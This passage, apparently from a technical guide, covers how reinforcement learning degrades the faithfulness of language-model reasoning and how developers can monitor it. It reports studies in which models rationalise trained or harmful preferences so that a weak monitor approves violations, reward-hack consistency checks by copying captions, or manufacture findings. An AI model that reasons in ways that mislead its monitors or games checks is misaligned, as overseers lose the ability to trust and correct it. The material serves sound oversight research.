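Another test for multiple-choice questions needs no judge. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the options and has the model answer again. If the reasoning determines the answer, the model should choose the same option under its new letter. The study also found that GRPO raised accuracy but reduced consistency.

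### Rewarding consistency

The obvious remedy is to reward consistency as well as correctness. Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a right answer only if Qwen3 judged the reasoning consistent with it, which kept accuracy and consistency from diverging during training.

Training became unstable and often collapsed when they combined the consistency reward with data augmentation. To teach the model to check text against the image, they had added an extra caption or a ready-made opening for the reasoning to 40% of the questions in the augmented data, and half of these additions were false. Augmentation alone made the model better at resisting false captions.

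In one example, a caption wrongly identified the item between the hummus and the chocolates as celery. The model trained with augmentation alone described the picture itself and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both methods copied the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged copying, because copying a true caption produces a correct answer and reasoning that agrees with it, so the model can earn the full reward without looking at the image.

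Other consistency rewards have worked better, though not in every test. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to score consistency and added its score to the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, inconsistency on a set of visual puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and accuracy barely changed. But for the 3-billion-parameter version, inconsistency on one mathematics benchmark rose from 10% to 15%.

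Jia, Zhang and Jiang had a judge rank the correct rollouts for each question by the quality of their reasoning. With three correct rollouts and no ties, the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a wrong answer still gets 0, so even a badly argued right answer beats a wrong one. The last row of the table above shows the results. Part of that gain might come from reasoning that merely appeals to judges, but the rise in accuracy can't, because accuracy doesn't depend on a judge.

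All these rewards put direct pressure on the reasoning. A model can satisfy a consistency reward by changing its answer to follow the reasoning, or by rewriting the reasoning to suit an answer it would have given anyway. Both raise the consistency score, so a developer who uses such a reward needs the editing tests to find out which has happened.

### What a model learns before reinforcement learning

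Consistency may also depend on what the model knew before reinforcement learning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess, first by fine-tuning it on data from a chess engine and then by reinforcement learning with rewards for legal and strong moves. One version learned mainly from single best moves, with no explanation. Another learned mainly from lines of play, which gave the next four to six moves by both sides and the resulting change in the position's value. A third learned from best moves and then from lines.

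Each table cell gives the values before and after reinforcement learning. The reasoning score, from 1 to 10, is the average of a language model's scores for how effective the reasoning was, how efficient it was, and how well it matched the chosen move. Move quality is the move's rank among all legal moves, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Fine-tuned on | Reasoning score | Move quality | Legal share of moves mentioned |
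|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 5.0 → 2.2 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% |
| Lines of play | 4.9 → 5.1 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% |
| Best moves, then lines | 5.1 → 4.8 | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% |

All three versions learned to play better, but the best-move version's reasoning stopped matching its moves. In one rollout, it considered moving its king and then activating its rooks, but moved a pawn it had never mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this version had learned to choose good moves directly but had little ability to explain them, so it may have been rationalising moves it had already settled on. Training on lines of play teaches a model how a position develops, which gives it something relevant to write.

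The protection seems to require a lot of data. In smaller runs, with a quarter as much fine-tuning, the reasoning scores of the models trained on lines also fell, from 4.2 to 2.4 in one case and from 4.7 to 3.1 in another. The scores are also rough, since the judge's ratings of how well the reasoning matched the move had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers. Still, a fall from 5.0 to 2.2 is large, and readers can check the pawn example without relying on the judge.

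### Reasoning that argues for the wrong action

Consistency checks can't detect rationalisation, because the reasoning supports the action. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how rationalisation develops. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to prefer one kind of answer, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. In other runs, they trained it to comply with harmful requests. They based the reward only on the answers, not on the reasoning. They then tested the model with written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

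As training went on, the model followed the principles less often. At first, its reasoning generally applied them fairly, but later it increasingly twisted them to justify what training had taught it to do. In one case, where the principles favoured long-term benefit, the model dismissed the larger delayed reward, writing "I may not even need it in a year". The same change occurred in all five settings, including pairs in which the researchers trained for opposite preferences.

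Howe and Carroll measured the change with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its ratings were within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases. In the main tests, the prompt for most tasks asked the model being tested to state its preferred answer before considering the principles, which encouraged rationalisation to some extent. Without that instruction, the trend usually remained but was less smooth.

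They also tested whether the reasoning misled a monitor, the original Llama 3 8B, which judged whether each answer obeyed the principles. As training progressed, there were more cases where the monitor correctly flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 test cases at any stage of training.

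The growing number for the small monitor is hard to interpret because violations also became more common, giving it more chances to be misled. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, and they didn't report how often the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation it would otherwise have missed. But the individual reversals show that reading the reasoning can cause a weak monitor to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

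A developer can turn this comparison into a check by having the monitor judge the action first alone and then with the reasoning. If the reasoning changes the verdict from a violation to an approval, a stronger model or a person should review the case. Howe and Carroll worry that a small monitor won't pass a case on if it approves the action because of the reasoning. Keeping the first verdict avoids this problem because the change in verdict triggers the review.

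### Planting a known influence

It is hard to tell whether reasoning leaves out the real cause of an action when nobody knows what the cause was. A planted-hint test solves this by adding a cause. The tester asks a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as the professor's support for option B in the study by Macar and colleagues. If the hint changes the answer to B, the tester checks whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason:

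$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option and credit the hint}}{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option}}.$$

A tester can finally expose the capital-letters agent by sending it the same refund request in ordinary type and in capitals. If the agent pays only when the request is in capitals, but its reasoning mentions only dates, the reasoning has left out what decided the case.

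As in the editing tests, some answers would have changed anyway. Suppose 30 answers switch to option B when the hint is added, but 6 switch when the question is asked again without it. The hint then accounts for only about 24 of the switches. If 12 responses credit the hint, the disclosure rate is about 50% (12 of 24), not 40% (12 of 30). A passing mention shouldn't count as credit. For example, a model might write "the professor says B, but I'll work it out" and then reach B through a faulty calculation, which mentions the hint but denies its influence.

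Early results were discouraging. As Zhao and colleagues summarise them, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave plausible explanations which left out or misrepresented the biases behind their answers. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models often used hints to get the right answer without mentioning them.

A more recent study, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), uses a variant of the test. It inserts the hint into the model's own reasoning, where it reliably changes the output, and then asks the model to explain its answer. Qwen3-8B almost never disclosed the hint, whether it was plausible or blatantly inappropriate. The much larger Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible hints more often, but only 17.9% of the blatantly inappropriate ones. Because the hint is already in the reasoning, the test measures whether the model explains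 its answer honestly afterwards, not whether its reasoning is complete. The study also excludes closed models, because their reasoning isn't public.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, since a model may not have written down everything that influenced it. In its experiments, sampling more responses made it more likely that at least one mentioned the hint. The paper takes this as evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning in every response, including those that didn't mention it.

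That inference is weak because, if each response had an independent 20% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten did, no matter what happened in the responses that omitted it. The conclusion may still be right, and it fits the finding by Macar and colleagues that a hint can influence reasoning throughout without appearing in it. But a monitor usually has only one response to read, so the omission matters whether or not the conclusion is right.

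### Evidence that outcome reward improves reasoning

There is also good evidence that outcome reward can make reasoning better. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, $\beta$ the chance when it is flawed, and $p$ the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of a rollout in GRPO is

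$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ with correct reasoning,} \qquad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ with flawed reasoning,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often, training favours it, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

Suppose half the rollouts reason correctly, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3. The average advantage is then +0.61 for correct reasoning and −0.61 for flawed reasoning. But the 30% of flawed rollouts that reach the right answer each get +0.82, the same as a rollout with correct reasoning and the right answer.

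To test the theory, Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used another language model to check the reasoning. Correct reasoning became more common from early in training, including on new problems. The researchers also fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on reasoning from different stages of the run. Copies trained on reasoning from later stages performed better, and the copy trained on the final model's reasoning was nearly as accurate as the final model.

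The improvement was incomplete. After 400 updates, the model answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time, but on the typical problem only about 70% of the correct answers came with correct reasoning. Once every rollout in a group reaches the right answer, the advantages are zero, so an outcome reward can't remove the remaining flaws in the reasoning.

These results are compatible with the decline in consistency, partly because the studies measure different things. Wen and colleagues checked whether the reasoning was correct, while Zhao and colleagues checked whether it matched the answer. In the best-move version of the chess experiment, for example, the share of illegal moves in the reasoning fell from 52% to 17%, even as the reasoning lost its connection to the model's move. A model can also lower that share by mentioning fewer or simpler moves. Similarly, Li and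 colleagues found that training made a model's image descriptions more useful to another model, while the first model's own scores came to depend on them less.

The theory also suggests that outcome reward will do little to improve reasoning when a model can often answer correctly without sound reasoning, because $\beta$ is then close to $\alpha$. With $\beta$ at 0.85 in the example above, the average advantage of correct reasoning falls from 0.61 to 0.08. This may happen with a vision-language model that recognises the answer in the picture, or a chess model that already knows a good move. In hard mathematics, a lucky guess is much less likely, so the reward depends more on whether the reasoning is sound.

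Cao and colleagues found more inconsistency in mathematics and puzzles than in simple visual questions, which doesn't fit this account neatly, because reasoning should matter more in mathematics and puzzles. Two possible explanations are that their small models reasoned too poorly for it to help, and that their judge counted reasoning without a conclusion as inconsistent, which is probably more common on hard problems. To measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a particular task, a developer can have a judge mark the reasoning in a sample of rollouts as correct or flawed, without seeing the final answers, and then compare how often the answers in each group were right. If the two rates are close, there is little reason to expect outcome reward to improve the reasoning on that task.

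## Running the checks during training

Running every check on every rollout would take more compute than the training itself, so a developer needs a schedule. That schedule should include checks before the end of training, as work by Jin and colleagues on models that reason in internal states instead of words shows. They edited logic puzzles so that the right answer changed, then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle followed the edit. During one stretch of training, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while this rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A model trained by another method had almost never followed the edits. Both models had low rates late in training, so testing only their final checkpoints would not have shown that just one of them had lost an ability. Neither model learned by reinforcement learning, so the result supports tracking checkpoints but doesn't show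 what happens to written reasoning.

### What to fix before the run

The developer first needs a set of prompts that the model never trains on and that stays the same at every checkpoint. Jin and colleagues used the same 405 pairs of puzzles throughout. If the prompts change, the developer can mistake the effect of harder prompts for damaged reasoning. Rollouts from training are a poor substitute because the mix of prompts varies and the model may have practised some of them.

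The baseline comes from running the starting model with the same software and decoding settings as later checkpoints. The developer should also fix the judge's version, its instructions and its rule for handling reasoning that reaches no conclusion. If the judge is a hosted model that its provider might change, saving every judged text lets the developer rescore the whole run with a replacement.

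It helps to write down in advance what to do about each result, because a bad result is tempting to explain away while the reward is rising.

### A working schedule

The intervals below suit a run of about 400 updates. They are a starting point, since nobody has established the best spacing.

| When | What to check | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Reward, its spread within groups, entropy, length, empty reasoning, truncation, repetition | All training rollouts |
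| Every 20 updates | Mutual information, surprise under the starting model, word frequencies | 64 held-out prompts |
| Every 100 updates | Consistency, legibility, editing tests, planted hints, inputs to the reward code | Several hundred rollouts for consistency, fewer for expensive tests |
| Every 100 updates and after an alarm | People read transcripts | About 50 |

Saving a checkpoint takes only disk space, so the developer can save more often than this, especially early on. One of the Sokoban runs described earlier collapsed near update 10 without warning, and a developer with no checkpoint from before then would have had to start again.

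People need to read transcripts because some questions have no reliable automatic test. OpenAI found that late in one run, the model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. Half of the transcripts should be a random sample, because automatic flags find only problems that someone has already anticipated. If a problem affects 5% of rollouts, 50 random transcripts have a 92% chance of including at least one example, but if it affects 1%, the chance is only 39%. Checkpoint numbers should be hidden from readers so that they don't see decline just because they expect it.

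### How many rationales to judge

Suppose consistency starts at 95% and the developer wants to detect a fall to 88%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of one when the fall is real. The number of rationales needed from each checkpoint is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.95(0.05)+0.88(0.12)\,]}{(0.95-0.88)^2} \approx 245.$$

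With only 50 rationales from each checkpoint, the test would miss this fall about three times in four. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 from each.

The formula assumes that the rationales are independent. Sixteen rollouts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than 16 rollouts on different prompts. If the correlation within a prompt is 0.2, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, from 245 to 980 rationales. Taking one rationale from each of 245 prompts is more efficient.

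False alarms also accumulate. Five measures tested at four checkpoints make 20 tests, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

Tests that share a baseline aren't fully independent, so the real figure will differ somewhat. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but raises the required sample from 245 to about 467.

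Another option is to keep the 5% level and act only if a second test confirms the fall. This also reduces the false alarm rate to 0.25% per test or less, and requires an extra sample only after an alarm. The second test needs new rationales from the baseline too, because reusing an unusually good baseline sample could cause both alarms. However, two tests with 80% power both detect a real fall only 64% of the time. If they miss a lasting fall, the tests at the next checkpoint may still detect it.

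### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Suppose it catches 80% of mismatches between reasoning and action, and wrongly flags 5% of matches. If the true mismatch rate is 12%, the judge reports

$$0.80\times0.12+0.05\times0.88=0.14.$$

The developer can recover the true rate by reversing the calculation:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}=\frac{0.14-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=0.12.$$

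The correction removes the bias but does not make the judge more sensitive to change. When true consistency falls from 95% to 88%, the rate measured by the judge falls from 91.25% to 86%. This drop is smaller and the measurements are noisier, so detecting it with the same power takes about 570 rationales per checkpoint instead of 245.

To estimate the two error rates, people have to label some rationales without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should repeat this at later checkpoints because the judge may become less accurate as the style of reasoning changes. If its catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, it would flag 10.4% of rationales when the true rate was 12%. Correcting with the old catch rate would then give an estimate of 7.2%.

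The labelled sample also needs plenty of sound rationales. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a language model trained to look for hidden misbehaviour in other models. This auditor raised too many false alarms unless its training also included harmless models. A judge tested only on bad reasoning could also raise too many false alarms without anyone noticing.

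### A run of 400 updates

The following run is invented. It trains the refund agent with a reward for correct decisions and a penalty for long reasoning, plus an entropy bonus in the training objective. The mutual information estimate covers whole texts and uses 64 held-out claims, so its maximum is 4.16. The consistency estimate uses 570 rationales per checkpoint and corrects for the judge's errors.

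| Update | Mean reward | Entropy | Mutual information | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 95% | Record the baseline |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 3.8 | 95% | Continue |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 94% | Inspect |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.4 | 88% | Branch from update 100 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 79% | Stop |

At update 100, the agent is making better decisions and its reasoning still identifies the claim. The operator has no reason to intervene.

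By update 200, the reward and entropy still look healthy, but the reasoning reveals much less about the claim. This could be a false alarm. If the agent used to write "12 is under 30" and now writes "within the limit", many valid claims will share the same text even though the agent is still checking the date. The operator can change 12 days to 40 in some prompts and see whether the reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion. Scoring the texts with the starting model is also worthwhile, in case the scorer is what changed. If the reasoning follows the date, the run can continue. In this example it mostly doesn't, so the operator reads transcripts and tests consistency more often.

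At update 300, consistency has fallen to 88%, and a fresh sample from both checkpoints confirms the drop. The most likely explanation is that the agent's decisions now depend less on what it writes, though only the editing tests can check this directly. The operator starts a branch, a new run that continues from the update 100 checkpoint with a changed setting. Update 200 would be a worse starting point because the reasoning was already becoming generic by then. The original run continues for comparison.

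This alarm could be false if the judge misclassifies rationales written in the new style. For example, it might count vague reasoning with no conclusion as a mismatch. People should label a sample of flagged and unflagged rationales from update 300, and the operator should use those labels to re-estimate the judge's error rates and recalculate the mismatch rate.

By update 400, the judge flags mismatches in about 21% of rationales. Consistency could be unchanged only if the judge's false-flag rate had risen from 5% to nearly 18%. To check this, people can pick out 100 consistent rationales and count how many the judge flags. If it flags about 5, the decline is real, and the operator should stop the original run. The rising reward doesn't justify continuing if the developer needs reasoning that people can use to oversee refunds.

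### Finding the cause

A fall in one run could be due to chance. The operator should repeat the branch with different random seeds, and also run branches with nothing changed, because restarting alone might alter the outcome. Even if the change has no effect, with three seeds per setting there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three changed runs will do better than all three unchanged ones. More seeds are needed even if the operator judges thousands of rationales from a single pair of runs.

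The operator can then remove one reward or regularisation term at a time. For the refund agent, one set of branches would have no length penalty and another would have no entropy bonus. If either term alone can cause the damage, removing just one will not help, so a third set should omit both. Jin and colleagues used a similar method when their models lost responsiveness at a particular stage of training. They delayed that stage, and the models lost responsiveness correspondingly later.

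Branches take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to narrow down the causes with the existing rollouts first. Running three settings with three seeds each for 200 updates takes 1,800 updates in total, 4.5 times as many as the original run.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as the use of generic reasoning, more common. The authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, observe that people mostly argue about these pressures qualitatively, and want measurements that could test those arguments. They report verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

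In separate work, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how a trait changes in one update. Let $s$ be a text's score for the trait, and let $\omega$ be the text's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the average score is

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term, called selection, is positive when the update makes texts with the trait more likely. The second, called transmission, measures how the score of the same text changes. It is zero when the score depends only on the prompt and the text, but it can be nonzero when the score comes from the model's internal activity.

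If 20% of rationales are generic and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as likely, their share rises to 22%. The selection term is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, which matches the increase of 2 percentage points. A developer can estimate the selection term by sampling texts from one checkpoint, scoring them for the trait, and calculating how likely the same texts are under the next checkpoint.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered four-option arithmetic questions. The prompt included another person's suggestion, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training and ran three seeds for each setting. In a test on 512 held-out questions, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion if suggestions had been right at least half the time during training,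 and hardly any if they had been right 25% of the time or less. The formula's estimate of the total change was within 3.3 percentage points of the direct measurement in every setting.

In a second test, the researchers tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity for 20 updates. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. They froze the layers up to the point of measurement to make the transmission term zero, but they acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in a real run.

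The equation is true by definition, so these experiments show that samples can estimate it accurately, but not that it identifies causes. It accounts for a change that has already happened and does not forecast the next one. It may also be harder to estimate accurately for long reasoning than for short answers. If an update makes each token of a 5,000-token rationale 0.1% more likely, the whole text becomes about 148 times as likely, so a few texts can dominate the estimate.

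To connect a trait to a particular reward term, the operator can use an approximation from *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026). In an idealised update with step size $\eta$, a feature $f$ changes by about

$$\Delta\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\eta\operatorname{Cov}(f,r).$$

If the reward $r$ is a sum of terms, the covariance is the sum of the terms' covariances. Suppose half the refund agent's rationales in each group are generic. Compared with the others, they earn 0.02 less for correctness but lose 0.06 less to the length penalty. With an even split, each covariance is a quarter of the difference, so correctness contributes −0.005 and the length penalty +0.015. The total is +0.01, and only the length penalty makes it positive, so that is the first term to remove in a branch. With GRPO, the operator should divide each contribution by its group's standard deviation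 before averaging across groups.

This calculation cannot assess the entropy bonus, which is outside the reward. A real update to a neural network also affects texts outside the sample. Removing a term can also have side effects. According to the same paper, if a reward model gives more credit for formatting, longer responses may also earn more, because formatting and length tend to occur together. The branch is still needed to confirm the cause.

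*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) measured how much each part of a search agent contributed to the accuracy it gained from training. The trained and original versions shared each rollout, dividing four roles between them: writing the reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the search query and giving the final answer. Running all 16 combinations divided the gain among the roles without any retraining. Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models and those that already formatted their answers well, giving the final answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. For an operator whose agent has become less consistent, a similar result would suggest looking at how training rewards the action, though it wouldn't identify the responsible term.

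### Keeping some checks out of training

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an output shows an unwanted trait. If the penalty uses the same score as the alarm, that score can improve without the problem getting better. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor which works well early in training may stop detecting reward hacking once its verdicts affect the reward. When Rosu and Wang rewarded their auditor with scores for individual investigations, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

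Suppose that 12% of rationales are mismatched at the start of training, and the judge from the earlier example detects 80% of them. Training against the judge then replaces all of these mismatches with ones it can't detect, leaving the true rate at 12%. The judge now flags none of the mismatched rationales and 5% of the matched ones, which is 4.4% of the total. Correcting this figure with the judge's original error rates gives an estimate slightly below zero, so the developer concludes that the problem has disappeared.

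Using the measure to choose among checkpoints has a weaker version of the same effect, even if the measure never enters the reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true consistency of 90%, and the developer judges 245 rationales from each without error. The highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 93.6% consistent on average, purely by chance. If some checkpoints are better at misleading the judge, choosing the highest score will favour those too. Keeping the last checkpoint avoids this bias, but *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is also a selection rule, and that in unstable runs the last checkpoint can be much worse than an earlier one.

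Developers can use one set of prompts for routine alarms, another for choosing checkpoints, and a third only for the final candidate. Separate prompts reduce the effect of chance but don't protect against a model that has learned to mislead a particular judge, so the final check should use a different judge or a different kind of test. For example, a developer who uses consistency scores to choose among the refund agent's branches could save the planted-hint test and a set of human readings for the end.

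If the developer changes the training to fix a problem found in the final check, the next candidate needs to be checked with new prompts. After several rounds of such changes, the developer needs a new kind of test.

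## Changing the training to keep the reasoning intact

A developer who finds damaged reasoning can return to an earlier checkpoint, but the same training will probably damage it again. The mildest remedies change which prompts the model learns from or how much an update can change the model, and they don't score the reasoning. Others supply corrected reasoning or reward certain kinds of reasoning. These can repair more, but they put optimization pressure directly on the reasoning text.

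### Choosing prompts with varied rewards

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained only on the prompts in each batch whose rewards had the highest standard deviation. In Frozen Lake with PPO, training on every prompt led to a collapse at about update 100. Keeping 75% of the prompts delayed the collapse to update 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. Filtering helped GRPO less, and it made little difference in WebShop, where rewards already varied a lot.

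A fixed percentage can keep too much. If only one prompt in eight has varied rewards, keeping half the batch retains three that teach the model almost nothing. *RAGEN-2* therefore keeps a fixed share of the variance. It ranks the $P$ prompts from the highest reward variance, $V_1$, to the lowest, $V_P$, and keeps the smallest number $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i \;\ge\; \rho \sum_{i=1}^{P} V_i,$$

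usually with $\rho = 0.9$. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 4, 2, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The total is 14, and 90% of that is 12.6. The top three add up to 12 and the top four to 13, so the model trains on four prompts.

The table shows the highest success rate a 3-billion-parameter model reached during training. MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

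| Task | PPO, all prompts | PPO, filtered | GRPO, all prompts | GRPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 67.0% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Countdown | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

Filtering raised peak success in 30 of the 40 combinations of task, model and algorithm in the paper's main comparison, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 2. Apart from Frozen Lake with GRPO, the losses were at most 1.2 points, or about six of the 512 validation problems. The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain, since it ranges from about 3 to 20 points in the paper's other comparisons.

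Filtering also made the reasoning more specific to each prompt. In one Sokoban comparison, the share of reasoning texts that the detector matched to their own prompts rose from 54% to 84%. When Wang and colleagues reversed a similar filter and kept the prompts with the least variance, the share fell from 89% to 47%, and peak success fell from 44% to 29%. Similarly, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on excessively hard tasks hardly improved monitorability, while training on tasks of medium difficulty improved it more. Tasks of medium difficulty also tend to have high reward variance, because some rollouts succeed and others fail.

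Calculating the reward variances for the filter takes less than 0.1% of the time for each update, and training on fewer prompts made updates 26% to 41% faster. However, the developer still has to generate the rollouts that the filter discards. Strict filtering may also narrow what the model explores, and Wang and colleagues warn that a capable model could inflate its reward variance to influence which prompts the filter keeps.

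### When the filter fails

If all the prompts have similar variance, the filter has little basis for choosing among them. With 32 prompts of equal variance, it would keep 29 and discard three arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. In the example with eight prompts, the standard deviation is 2.03 and the mean is 1.75, so the ratio is 1.16.

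They report this ratio for three settings. It was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings, where filtering raised success by 4.6 and 3.2 points. In Frozen Lake with GRPO, it was 0.33, and filtering lowered success by 5 points, compared with 3 points in the table, where the batches were arranged differently. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, and the only low ratio comes from a different game, so something else about that game could explain why filtering lowered success there.

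A developer also can't tell from the ratio whether every variance is tiny. If all eight variances in the example were 100 times smaller, the ratio and the selection would be the same. GRPO would then amplify trivial differences, such as one failed Sokoban attempt taking fewer moves than another. The developer therefore needs a minimum for the variance itself. Wang and colleagues stopped a run if its reward variance stayed below 10% of the early average for five updates in a row.

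High reward variance doesn't help either if it comes from luck. In the Frozen Lake experiment with increasingly random moves, filtering kept its advantage with up to half the moves random, but lost it at 80% and above. At that point, rewards differed mainly because of where the agent happened to slip.

### What regularisation can preserve

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from PPO training improved peak success and delayed collapse. This seems to conflict with the picture game and GPT-2 experiments described in the first section, where a KL penalty kept the language varied or recognisable.

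The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *RAGEN* tracked success and stability, so it doesn't show how removing the penalty affected readability. Its small models also started out bad at the games, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages better play as well as stranger wording. A developer who needs readable reasoning has a reason to keep the penalty even if it lowers the reward somewhat. A compromise might be to apply it only to the reasoning tokens and let the actions change freely, though better actions may need different reasoning.

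A KL penalty can preserve the reference model's good reasoning, but it cannot create reasoning that the reference model lacks. In *RAGEN-2*, changing the strength of the KL penalty or the entropy bonus affected the variety of the reasoning more than its dependence on the prompt, and too strong an entropy bonus made training unstable. The bonus can keep several phrasings in use, but it rewards varied boilerplate as much as varied analysis. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* links gains in monitorability to lower entropy, which suggests that keeping entropy high could sometimes be counterproductive.

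Asymmetric clipping sets a higher limit for raising a token's probability in a single update than for lowering it. PPO and GRPO normally stop encouraging a token in a successful rollout once its probability has risen by 20%, for example from 1% to 1.2%. *RAGEN* raised this limit to 28%, or 1.28% in the example, and kept the limit on decreases at 20%. The change mainly helps rare tokens, because a token that starts at 90% reaches 100% before either upper limit applies. With PPO, it improved peak success and delayed collapse. But the higher limit applies equally to rare tokens in good ideas and in garbled phrases, so it can reinforce both.

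Resetting the reference model, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, weakens the KL penalty. The best model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, by the formula in the first section. If that model becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $k$ rounds the penalty's effective strength is $\beta/k$.

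In this ideal case, equally rewarded texts still keep their original relative probabilities. In real training, an odd phrase can also spread through chance or correlation, and each reset builds its new frequency into the reference. If the phrase doubled in frequency before every reset, it would be about 1,000 times as common after ten resets. This is a mathematical argument, not an experimental result. A developer who resets the reference should at least keep the original model to measure drift.

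### Correcting the reasoning

In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues tried to prevent collapsed reasoning by rewriting it during training. Their main test was Points24, a game in which an agent looks at four playing cards and builds an expression equal to 24, one symbol at a time. At each step, GPT-4o checks whether the agent has read the cards correctly and reasoned soundly, and rewrites the thought if necessary. It can call a program that calculates possible solutions. The agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, then minimises

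$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\text{action}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}(\text{corrected thought}).$$

The agent learns its actions from the game's reward and its reasoning by imitating the corrected thoughts. The training set for imitation includes every correction made so far.

The agent solved 17.5% of the games, compared with 2.5% for PPO with outcome reward alone. An agent that learned from the corrections without reinforcement learning solved 11%, so imitation probably accounts for more than half of the gain. The corrector itself, GPT-4o with the same program, solved 13.5%. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, peak success was 17% with corrections and 4% without.

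The corrections had to continue and be good. When the researchers gradually reduced the weight on imitation, the agent did not get the improvement, and its reasoning could collapse again. Without the program, GPT-4o's corrections were poor and performance did not improve. Numerical scores from a judge also failed to raise the success rate, perhaps because the agent can't learn from a low score what it should have written.

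GTR has to call a second model at every step. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) describes this as costly and slow, and instead builds a teacher by merging checkpoints from the same training run. This saves money, but if the checkpoints have already begun to collapse, the teacher may pass on some of the damage.

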